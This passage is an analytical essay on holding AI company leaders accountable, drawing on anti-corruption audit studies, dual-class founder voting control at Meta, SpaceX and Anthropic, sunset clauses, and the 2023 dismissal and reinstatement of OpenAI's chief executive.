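Here *μ* is the average gain available in a second term, *E* is the satisfaction of holding office, and *δ* is a number below one, because people value the future less than the present. The threat of losing office therefore deters small thefts but not sufficiently large ones. It would also fail to deter a chief executive who could gain more from one decision, such as changing the company's voting rules, than from several more years in the job. Because the threat can make self-serving leaders behave well, good behavior under it is not evidence of good character.

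In the Brazilian data, the prospect of re-election reduced corruption more where elections were competitive, which suggests that mayors with a comfortable lead felt freer to steal. This is evidence against the idea that insecurity might make corruption worse because politicians who expect to lose may take what they can while they can.

Voters also have to know about corruption to punish it. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan (2006) found that publishing audits before an election reduced incumbents' likelihood of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station. But in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, first-term and second-term mayors differed little in how much they stole. Perhaps reporters and prosecutors restrained second-term mayors, who no longer had to face voters.

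### How long the effect lasts

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) tested whether the effect of an audit lasts, using the same Brazilian programme. By early 2015 the programme had audited 1,949 municipalities, some of them more than once. Because a lottery chose the municipalities each time, those audited before could be compared with those undergoing their first audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before.

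A past audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate from a model that fear of such legal costs accounts for 72% of the reduction in corruption. They found less evidence that audits worked by making mayors worry about re-election or by attracting better candidates. As with re-election, past audits had no effect on mismanagement that fell short of corruption.

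An 8% reduction is modest compared with Olken's, which was about 30% of the amount missing in villages without the promised audit. But Olken measured the response to a certain, imminent audit, while these mayors only remembered a past one. Avis and colleagues describe a third experiment, by Zamboni and Litschig, in which Brazil's audit agency told 120 municipalities in 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%. This supports Olken's conclusion in another country and at a much lower risk of audit, though the experiment was not an exact replication of his study.

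Timing seems to matter too. Avis and colleagues also cite research by Bobonis and others, who found that audit reports published just before an election in Puerto Rico reduced corruption only temporarily. Officials there could anticipate their audits, unlike officials in Brazil.

Some rules work by changing who stays in office. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) reports that the share of incumbents leaving politics rose by 13 percentage points after India began requiring all candidates for public office to disclose their assets. The incumbents who stayed became more likely to win, which suggests that voters thought the right people had left. Company founders are less likely to leave in response to such a rule, because they built the company and partly own it.

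### Having to explain a decision

Unlike a mayor who steals, a chief executive who releases a model too early may not be breaking the law, so experiments on moral hazard are more relevant to that case. Pitesa and Thau found in 2013 that people who felt powerful, or who held formal authority, made more self-serving decisions when others bore the risk. Such decisions became less common when people had to account for their reasons, and not only for their results. Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan start from these findings in *Perilous and Unaccountable*.

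Procedural accountability means having to justify how a decision was made, while outcome accountability means being judged only on how it turned out. The difference matters because most risks taken with other people's safety end without harm. If releasing a model carries a 2% chance of serious harm, a reviewer who judges only the outcome will be satisfied 98 times out of 100, and will often reward the leader for being quick. A reviewer who asks what testing the leader relied on can object to poor testing even when no harm follows.

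*Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus et al., 2012) reports three studies, some of them experimental, in which powerful leaders who had to answer for their actions behaved less self-servingly than powerful leaders who did not. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power. This pattern is encouraging because powerful leaders have the most opportunity to do harm.

In the 2009 thesis *The Dark Side of Leadership*, Rus investigated the same question by counting how many of 420 points leaders kept for themselves and, in another study, by asking leaders to rate their own conduct. Self-ratings are weak evidence here because leaders who expect to answer for their actions may also admit less. Rus also points out that it is often unclear how resources should be divided, since leaders can plausibly claim more than their subordinates. An executive can therefore take too much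 while sincerely believing it is fair pay, and having to explain the amount to someone else may reveal that the claim is weak.

Who asks for the explanation also matters. *How internal and external supervisors influence employees' self-serving decisions* (de Waal, Rink and Stoker, 2015) reports two studies in which supervisors inside an organisation curbed self-serving decisions more than external ones did, because their position gave them more power over employees. An internal safety team works for the chief executive, who holds the power in that relationship, so the finding does not imply that the team would restrain the chief executive.

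In 13 studies with 26,880 observations, Brady and colleagues found that among people with authority, those who were dominant, meaning they gain influence through intimidation and control, exploited moral hazard more than others did. Dominant people also preferred being judged on their results (outcome accountability) to being judged on how they made decisions (procedural accountability), and this preference helped to explain their behavior. The leaders who most need to justify their decisions may therefore argue most strongly for being judged on results, so a company should be wary of letting them choose how they are held accountable.

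There is less evidence for demanding reasons than for audits. Brady and colleagues call research on the psychological causes of moral hazard "surprisingly scant", and they cite only Pitesa and Thau for the claim that demanding reasons reduces moral hazard. Participants in such experiments also have little time to learn how to satisfy a reviewer, while executives have years and the help of a legal department.

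### Four conditions for an effective constraint

Taken together, the field studies and experiments suggest that a constraint is most likely to work under four conditions:

1. The leader can lose the post.
2. Someone is likely to detect a self-serving choice.
3. The leader does not choose the people who do the checking.
4. The leader has to give reasons before acting.

The difference between first-term and second-term mayors is the main evidence for the first condition. Olken's village results also support it, because the promised audit worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the money went missing in those villages. The role of the courts in Brazil shows that penalties other than dismissal can also work. The model of the mayors requires that leaders lose more from misconduct than they gain.

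Detection has the strongest experimental support because Olken's experiment varied it. People also learn from what happens to others. In Brazilian towns with local media, Avis and colleagues found that corruption fell by 7.5% for each additional neighboring town that was audited. In their model's simulations, a 10% increase in the probability of an audit reduced corruption among first-term mayors by 14.6%, whereas a 10% increase in legal penalties reduced corruption overall by 9.8%. These simulated estimates are rough, but they suggest that making detection more likely is at least as valuable as making punishment harsher.

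No study randomly varied who chose the checker, but part of Olken's experiment comes close. Some villagers received anonymous forms for commenting on the road project. The forms reduced missing money only where schools handed them out. Where village government helped distribute them, officials could direct them to their supporters. The Brazilian programme guarded against such influence by hiring auditors through a competitive examination, sending them in teams and having a central office choose which projects they inspected. Because these protections applied everywhere, the Brazilian studies can't show how much they contributed.

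The fourth condition has the least support, and Olken's study shows how it can fail. In every village, including those without the promised audit, officials received the money in three instalments and had to explain their spending at a public meeting before getting the second and third. On average, about 24% of the money went missing anyway. The village head normally issued the invitations, and most Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without one. Usually 30 to 50 people attended, mainly from the village elite. A chief executive who explains a release to a board of friends is in much the same position. Demanding reasons beforehand is therefore unlikely to achieve much unless the third condition also holds.

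### Where the comparison with AI executives fails

Directors or shareholders, rather than an electorate, may be able to remove the head of an AI developer, depending on who controls the votes. An executive also loses less by being removed than a mayor does. A mayor who leaves office loses access to the town's budget, while a founder who is removed as chief executive usually keeps a large shareholding and may keep the votes attached to it. In the model of the mayors, this smaller loss reduces the right-hand side of the inequality, so even a moderate gain from a self-serving choice could be worth the risk.

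The courts are also less likely to help. Most of the lasting effect of Brazil's audits came from the fear of legal action, but most of what an AI leader might gain from drift is legal. Brady and colleagues distinguish moral hazard from unethical behavior because in moral hazard the decision-maker has full authority to choose and breaks no official rule. Among the officials, the closest parallel is the British MPs who lawfully held company directorships. About half of Conservative MPs sat on company boards in 1975, when Parliament first required them to declare their outside interests, and about half still did in 2007. Disclosure may do little when nobody penalizes what it reveals.

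The most serious difference is that self-serving decisions about AI are hard to measure. Olken's engineers could dig up a road and estimate how much was missing. If a company releases a model after too little testing and nothing goes wrong, nobody can tell from the result whether the leader was reckless or had good judgment. Such decisions are more like the minor mismanagement in Brazil than like theft, and neither the prospect of re-election nor a past audit reduced that mismanagement.

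But records of how officials made decisions were informative in Indonesia, even though they rarely proved a crime. Olken compared villages within the same district and found that those scoring one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist, which covered things like receipts and competitive bidding, had 5.5 percentage points less money missing. Similarly, a reviewer who cannot measure the harm from a release might learn something by checking whether the company ran the tests it had planned and who approved any exceptions. The company would have to keep these records and show them to someone the chief executive did not appoint.

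## Founder control and how long it lasts

Brazilian mayors stole less when they faced re-election. Shareholders can put similar pressure on a chief executive because they elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. That pressure disappears when the chief executive controls the shareholder vote. Many technology company founders have this control, sometimes for life, while owning only a small fraction of the shares.

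### How votes come apart from ownership

A company with multi-class shares typically gives its founders shares with ten votes each and sells the public shares with one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of all the shares, each with *k* votes, and every other share has one vote. The founder's fraction of the votes is

*v* = *ks* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*)

A founder who owns 5% of the shares, with ten votes per share where everyone else has one, casts 50 votes for every 95 cast by others. That is 34.5% of the total, which gives the founder a great deal of influence but not a majority. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) puts the threshold for a majority at about 9.1% of the shares, or one in eleven.

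Selling ten-vote shares reduces a founder's voting power, but more slowly than it reduces their financial stake. A company can also issue nonvoting shares to all its shareholders, which the founder can then sell without losing votes. The table shows the effect for a founder who starts with 10%.

| What happens | Stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The founder holds only ten-vote shares | 10% | 52.6% |
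| The founder sells half of them | 5% | 34.5% |
| Instead, everyone receives one nonvoting share per share, and the founder sells those | 5% | 52.6% |
| Instead, everyone receives two nonvoting shares per share, and the founder sells those | 3.3% | 52.6% |

A founder's voting power can also grow when other shareholders sell. At more than 65% of the companies that Bebchuk and Kastiel examined, high-vote shares turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells. If early investors hold 15% of a company and its founder holds 5%, all in ten-vote shares, the founder has 17.9% of the votes. Once the investors have sold to the public, the founder has 34.5% without buying anything. A charter can also set founders' voting power directly, as Anthropic's does by giving its co-founders' single share 50.1% of the vote.

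Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that over 80% of controlling shareholders at companies whose shares carry unequal votes could keep control with less than 10% of the equity. The two founders of Snap, the maker of Snapchat, each owned about 18% of the equity after it went public in 2017. They could have sold down to 1.4% each and still controlled the company together.

A small stake matters because it changes which decisions pay. If a decision brings the founder a personal benefit *B* and lowers the company's value by *L*, the founder comes out ahead whenever

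*B* > *sL*

A personal benefit worth $100 million offsets a company loss of up to $200 million for a founder with a 50% stake, and up to $2 billion for a founder with a 5% stake. The benefit need not be money. Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples include building an empire, turning down a good offer for the company and staying on as chief executive. They point out that a controlling founder with a small stake faces neither of the usual restraints, since nobody can replace them and they bear little of the loss. At an AI developer, much of the possible harm would fall on outsiders and not be counted in *L*, the company's loss, so even a founder who owned every share would have too little reason to avoid it.

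### Control at Meta and SpaceX

Meta, which develops AI models, uses the ten-to-one voting structure. In April 2026 its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, held 60.8% of the votes with about 13.5% of the shares, according to figures in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026).

Zuckerberg tried to secure that control while owning less of the company. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, adopted a plan to issue nonvoting shares, which would have lowered the minimum stake he needed for a majority of the votes from 12.8% to about 4.3%. The plan required shareholders' approval, which his own votes provided. Some shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017. Google's founders had pushed through a similar change in 2012, although Bebchuk and Kastiel report that more than 85% of the unaffiliated public shareholders voted against it.

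Outside investors have continued to object. A shareholder proposal listed in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* asks the board to phase out the extra votes within about seven years. Its supporters say 84% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2024. Meta's board replies that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. In 2026 the board also opposed a proposal to publish how each class of shares had voted, which would have made the size of the outside opposition public. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reported that the outside proposals failed again that May.

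Elon Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger. SpaceX acquired his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026, after xAI had reportedly given up its status as a public benefit corporation. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes after the company's initial public offering at about 82.4%. In August he still had more than 82% of the votes and a 48.4% stake, which includes stock options and shares he has yet to earn, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing*.

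Musk owns most of SpaceX's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Holders of those shares also elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. According to Fortune (2026), fund overseers who objected to the arrangement wrote that "as a mathematical matter" he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

Some of these votes come from shares Musk has not earned. SpaceX granted him about 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote now but will own outright only if the company meets certain goals. For a billion of them, the goals include a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. The restricted shares carry about a fifth of the company's votes and outnumber the roughly 480 million Class B shares other people hold. If Musk sold every share he owns outright, he would lose his overall majority, but he could still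 choose most of the directors and block his own removal.

The kind of lawsuit that preceded Facebook's retreat would be much harder to bring against SpaceX. SpaceX's bylaws prohibit shareholders from suing as a group without the company's consent. Shareholders who sue on the company's behalf must hold, alone or together, 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price. SpaceX is a Texas company, but Delaware, the usual legal home of large US companies, has also relaxed its limits on controlling shareholders. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) predict that controlling shareholders of Delaware companies will gain substantial private benefits and that public investors will lose even more.

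### Whether founder-controlled companies do worse

Shareholders have often done well under founder control, at least at first. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks new listings, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with more than one class of shares returned about 19 percentage points more than similar stocks, while those with a single class returned 2.4 points less. Multiple share classes are also becoming more common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the US had them, including 15 of the 31 technology companies, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

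Founder control may not have caused these returns. Founders can demand more votes when investors are eager to own their company, so the most promising companies may be the ones that end up with unequal voting. Three years is also too short to test the main argument against founder control, which concerns its effects over decades.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) accept that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it goes public, but argue that this advantage fades as the founder ages and the industry changes. The founder may also sell shares, which weakens the incentive to look after the company's value. Even when their control has become harmful, founders have little reason to give it up. A founder with a 5% stake who gave up control would receive only 5% of the resulting gain in value, but would lose all the personal benefits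 of being in charge.

Their main example is the media company Viacom. Its controlling shareholder, Sumner Redstone, was a celebrated dealmaker when the company adopted unequal voting rights in 1990. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer stand, read, write or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of the equity but had no say in the dispute. A settlement left Redstone in control and prevented a court ruling on whether he was competent. The case illustrates how control can outlast the reasons for granting it, although Redstone's decline was not self-serving drift.

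In 2019 Bebchuk and Kastiel cited newer research as confirming that the costs of unequal voting rights rise, and the benefits fall, as companies age. That research included a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste of how the valuations of companies with unequal voting rights change over their lives. Bebchuk and Kastiel are not neutral judges of the research, because the prediction was theirs and Bebchuk had submitted an expert report in the litigation over Facebook's plan. A lower valuation could also mean that a founder has fallen behind the market rather than become more selfish.

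Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) come closer to measuring selfishness in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*. They compared US companies by how far insiders' share of the votes exceeded their financial stake. Where the gap was wider, chief executives were paid more and more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth. Outside shareholders also valued the company's cash less, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it. These are associations, since companies that choose a wide gap may differ in other ways, but they are what we would expect if founders respond to the inequality above.

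The payments company Block's purchase of Jay-Z's music streaming service illustrates the worry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Dual Class Dilemma* lists it among examples of controllers' misconduct that courts have not scrutinised. Jack Dorsey and another founder controlled Block with less than 11% of the equity, and Dorsey had the idea for the deal while spending the summer with his friend Jay-Z. A founder in that position may sincerely believe that a friend's company is a good investment.

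Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, found that private start-ups were worth less when their founders were still chief executive or controlled the board. Giving up control may have brought in money and better managers, or weak start-ups may have failed to attract investors who would insist that founders give up control. If the first explanation is right, some founders give up wealth to keep control, so a founder's willingness to give away money is poor evidence that they would give up power.

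*How Quickly Do CEOs Become Obsolete?* (Henderson, Miller and Hambrick, 2006) studied chief executives, not founders specifically, in the stable packaged food industry and the fast-changing computer industry. Food companies' performance tended to improve for much of a chief executive's tenure, while computer companies did best at the start and then declined. The AI industry is much more like computers than packaged food, so a safeguard that allows for a long tenure could act too late.

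Overconfidence is a separate problem. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they held their company stock options longer than a cautious person would. These executives made more acquisitions, and investors reacted worse to their deals. Their behavior does not look selfish, because they were risking their own money too. The study does not establish that years in office made them overconfident, since confident people may last longer in the job. An overconfident founder could still release a dangerous model in good faith, and shareholders could not step in if the founder held a majority of the votes.

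Nearly all of this research measures outcomes for shareholders, so it would count a hasty but profitable release as a success even if the release exposed the public to serious danger. The findings are therefore more informative about drift toward status and control, which tends to cost shareholders money, than about drift toward profit.

### Protection from investors

Founders of AI developers, unlike those of a messaging app, can defend their control on safety grounds. Investors may press a company to release models sooner or spend less on safety, and a founder with a majority of the votes can refuse. Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires protection from such pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly owned about 2% of the company, so one vote per share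 would have left him with little voting power after the listing.

The argument is sound as long as the founder cares more about safety than investors do. A founder who has drifted toward seeking wealth wants roughly what investors want, so taking away the extra votes would change little. But a founder who has drifted toward seeking status or control might spend recklessly to beat a rival, drive out colleagues who disagree, or refuse to hand over to a successor. Investors would often object because these things lower the company's value, but the founder could use the extra votes, which were meant to protect the mission, to overrule them.

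Nobody, including the founder, can be sure which kind of founder a company will have in ten years. The case for founder control therefore depends on whether pressure from investors is a larger danger than the founder's own drift. It may well be in the early years, when a company needs to raise enormous sums and its founders have had little time to change. But founders face more pressure to drift as the company grows, because they have more money and power to gain.

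The argument also justifies less control than founders usually take. To keep investors from overruling a safety decision, the founder or an independent body needs a veto over that decision. The founder doesn't need to choose most of the directors, and so control every other matter, or be impossible to dismiss. A founder who sincerely wants to protect the mission should be willing to be dismissed by people who have no financial interest in the company.

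### What different sunset clauses would end

A sunset clause ends special voting rights after a set time or event. Companies can tie it to the calendar, the founder's stake or something that happens to the founder, and these options address different risks.

| Clause | Control ends when | Would stop | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based | A fixed term runs out | A founder who drifts slowly or loses good judgment | A founder who drifts early |
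| Ownership-based | The founder's stake falls below a threshold | A founder who sells most of the shares but keeps the votes | A founder who keeps the shares |
| Event-based | The founder dies, leaves, becomes incapacitated or transfers the shares | An heir or buyer who would inherit control | A founder who stays |

A clause that ends founder control after a set time is the best suited to guarding against drift, because nobody has to prove that the founder has changed. Bebchuk and Kastiel suggest a term of ten or fifteen years, which shareholders unaffiliated with the founder could vote to extend. Snap's founders were 26 and 28 when the company went public, so without a time limit they could remain in control for fifty years or more. But ten years is a long time in AI, and a founder might make the company's most dangerous decisions in the first three. Shareholders would also probably vote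 to extend the control of a founder who had become reckless in ways that made them rich.

Clauses that end founders' extra votes when their ownership falls below a threshold could limit the gap between votes and stake, but most companies have no such clause or set the threshold too low to matter. Of the 122 companies in Bebchuk and Kastiel's 2019 study, 69 had no such clause, and 41 of the other 53 set the threshold at 10% of the equity or less. A founder with ten votes per share loses a guaranteed majority at 9.1% anyway, so a 10% threshold ends that control only slightly earlier. Snap's clause counts only the founders' high-vote shares, so they can sell their nonvoting shares without triggering it.

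At an AI developer, an ownership-based clause could also penalise the wrong founder, by taking control from one who gave most of their shares to charity and leaving it with one who kept them all. The clause still has some merit, because a founder who has given away their shares also loses less if the company's value falls.

Clauses that end a founder's control after a specified event mostly determine who holds control next. SpaceX's Class B shares convert to ordinary shares when transferred, with exceptions that include transfers to family members and for estate planning. SpaceX's description of the conversion rules includes no time limit and no provision for conversion if Musk stops working there. Anthropic's founder share expires after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders remaining in the company that holds it, so it could last as long as three of them stay. Clauses that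 depend on a founder's incapacity have a different problem because the founder can dispute the facts, as the fight over Redstone's competence suggests.

A clause tied to how the founder uses power would address self-serving choices more directly. For example, a charter could suspend the founder's extra votes whenever shareholders decide on a change that would increase the founder's control. There is reason to watch such changes especially closely, because students who led groups in experiments by Bendahan and colleagues became more selfish when they gained new options. A Delaware court gave weight to a similar safeguard when it declined to apply a strict standard of review to a plan for new share classes at the energy company NRG Yield, partly because most of the public investors had approved the plan.

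A sunset clause also transfers control to someone else. If the founder's shares become ordinary ones, majority control passes to the investors whom founder control was meant to keep out. An AI developer that adopts a sunset clause therefore needs another safeguard for its mission that remains in place after the founder's control ends.

The charter must also stop the founder from deleting the sunset clause alone. A founder with a voting majority can usually amend the charter, and could remove the clause a year before it takes effect unless other shareholders have a separate vote on the change. SpaceX's charter gives that protection to the wrong shareholders, since Class B holders can veto any change to their own rights, while the public's Class A shareholders have no separate vote on charter changes.

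## A board's power to dismiss the chief executive

A founder with a majority of the shareholder votes can block their own dismissal. Sam Altman had no such protection at OpenAI in November 2023. A nonprofit without shareholders controlled the company, and its directors chose their own successors and could dismiss him if they lost confidence in him. They dismissed him on November 17 and agreed four days later to take him back.

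A board has formal power to dismiss its chief executive if its vote is legally valid, and effective power if the decision stands. A leader weighing a self-serving choice has reason to fear only effective power. In the model of Brazilian mayors, an official forgoes a private gain *r* if it is no larger than *δ*(*μ* + *E*), the value of staying in office. If a dismissal would hold only with probability *p*, the official forgoes the gain only when

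*r* ≤ *pδ*(*μ* + *E*)

If only one in four of a board's dismissals holds, the largest gain it can deter a chief executive from pursuing is a quarter of what it would be if every dismissal held.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

OpenAI's board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman. The other four voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were independent directors with no shares in the company.

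OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors in doing their job. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he quit.

Most of the staff then threatened to leave: 700 of 770 employees, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). Many had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI paid them partly in shares they had few chances to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an unsigned chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, reports that outside investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. After Altman's return, a sale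 closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's $29 billion.

Microsoft made the threat more credible by offering jobs to all of OpenAI's employees. It had no seat on the board, but it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that nobody had warned him of the dismissal and that the directors would not give him specific reasons for it. He called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He had wanted to hire Altman and Brockman partly to keep them from joining Google or Elon Musk's company xAI, or starting a rival. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that three days after the dismissal, Nadella was signaling that Microsoft would play a bigger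 role in OpenAI's governance.

The directors reversed the decision themselves; no court or shareholder overruled them. Sutskever voted with them because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he testified, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). In principle, the directors could have refused to reinstate Altman. In *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial record of his testimony from October 2025, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think these were among them. When nearly all the staff may leave, a board can uphold a dismissal only if its members would rather lose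 the company than reinstate its leader.

The board kept its formal power to dismiss Altman, but of the four directors who had used it, only D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him, and Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the directors, Altman and the reviewers say

Toner, a former director, testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). McCauley, another former director, testified about "repeated crisis events" and doubts that the directors could believe what Altman told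 them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Much of the independent directors' written evidence came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever prepared at their request. He began it by alleging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against each other. Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email. He withheld it from Altman because he felt that, if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

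This account explains the secrecy and the timing. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer clearly had a majority. The majority needed to remove him was still vulnerable. After Toner published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI, Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. Her departure would have left only three directors to outvote Altman and Brockman.

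The directors' distrust is a weaker explanation for how little they checked. Sutskever testified that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. He named several people who could confirm or dispute the allegations, but he did not speak to them and knew of no director who had. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had believed that Altman tried to avoid an internal safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. By 2025 he realised that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or what Altman had wanted.

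Altman accepts that trust broke down but denies deceiving anyone. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If he is right, the directors could still have been sincere when they dismissed him over poor communication and second-hand complaints. His account is harder to reconcile with Murati's testimony, which did not depend on Sutskever's memo. She said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board (Futurism). A false statement can be an honest mistake, so her testimony does not by itself prove that he intended to deceive.

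The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board, examining more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board's public statement accurately described its reasons. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but too quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

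That last finding doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without proving that it must. The summary doesn't include a judgment on whether Altman had been candid. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the reviewers' finding implies. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", and a chief executive who gives false information about safety reviews undermines both trust and safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board can't accept a chief executive releasing a model without a required safety review and misleading others about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid expert and was answering a hypothetical question, so his testimony is not evidence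 that Altman did this.

Most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. Altman was a defendant, and Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. The committee that hired WilmerHale was part of a board that took office as Altman returned, although Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

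This evidence does not show that Altman had drifted, because it mainly describes his conduct in the few years before his dismissal and offers little to compare it with. Sutskever's memo repeated a second-hand claim, which he never checked, that Altman had behaved similarly in an earlier job. If true, this would be evidence of a long-standing habit rather than drift. A self-serving motive is also unproven. Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about owning roughly a third of Helion, an energy company due to supply OpenAI's data centers, but the directors had not mentioned such interests when they dismissed him. The case is more informative about what would happen if a board detected drift in a popular chief executive.

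### Amoral drift

There are two theories about the lesson of the reversal. The first is that commercial pressure eventually defeats directors who try to put a mission ahead of profit. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this form of mission drift "amoral drift".

Hart and Zingales were writing about public companies. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by polluting more. Many shareholders may dislike pollution, but each knows that their few shares will not decide the outcome, so each accepts the higher price. Directors who want to keep control then have a reason to pollute before a bidder appears. Directors may also wrongly believe that the law requires them to maximise profit.

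OpenAI's directors answered to no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure on them came from "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and whose work or resources the company cannot do without. An ordinary investor who disagrees with the board can sell, sue or complain, but OpenAI's researchers could stop its research, and Microsoft could cut off its computing power. Altman once said OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed without Microsoft's servers. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders while giving a share of the profits to the employees and suppliers it depended on most, who posed the greater threat to the board's independence.

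This theory fits the reversal well, but the evidence about employees' motives is thin, and the chapter describes its account as speculation. Employees, with or without shares, may have backed Altman because they liked him or because they objected to a dismissal nobody had explained to them. Sutskever, who owned shares, testified that he was not worried about losing them, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. Researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by comparing how employees with large and small holdings reacted.

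The theory also does not explain the dismissal itself. If profit-seeking stakeholders had already captured OpenAI, its directors probably would not have removed a chief executive whom those stakeholders wanted to keep. The directors were able to ignore investors until after the vote, which suggests that insulating a board does change what it tries to do.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter start from the opposite worry, that directors whom investors cannot replace may do too much and end up harming both investors and the mission. They call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company.

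When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board on which nine directors chose their own colleagues and successors. The board could override Unilever to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever ran the operations and finances. The two sides kept their disputes private for about two decades. In July 2021, because the directors opposed sales in the occupied territories, they had Ben & Jerry's announce, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract.

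Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories, including the sales the directors had wanted to stop.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes by dismissing Altman, who then returned. The researchers reportedly most concerned with safety later left to start competing companies, so the mission may have suffered too. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk, because a nonprofit parent still appoints the company's directors. They expect future companies to prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a supermajority of shareholders can remove the trust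 that elects most of the board.

Their theory rests on two failures. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. They acknowledge that such boards may sometimes work, and that they do not know whether insulated directors at OpenAI are good for society. The two decades before 2021 are some evidence for the arrangement. Ben & Jerry's directors say that in 2008 Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory after they objected.

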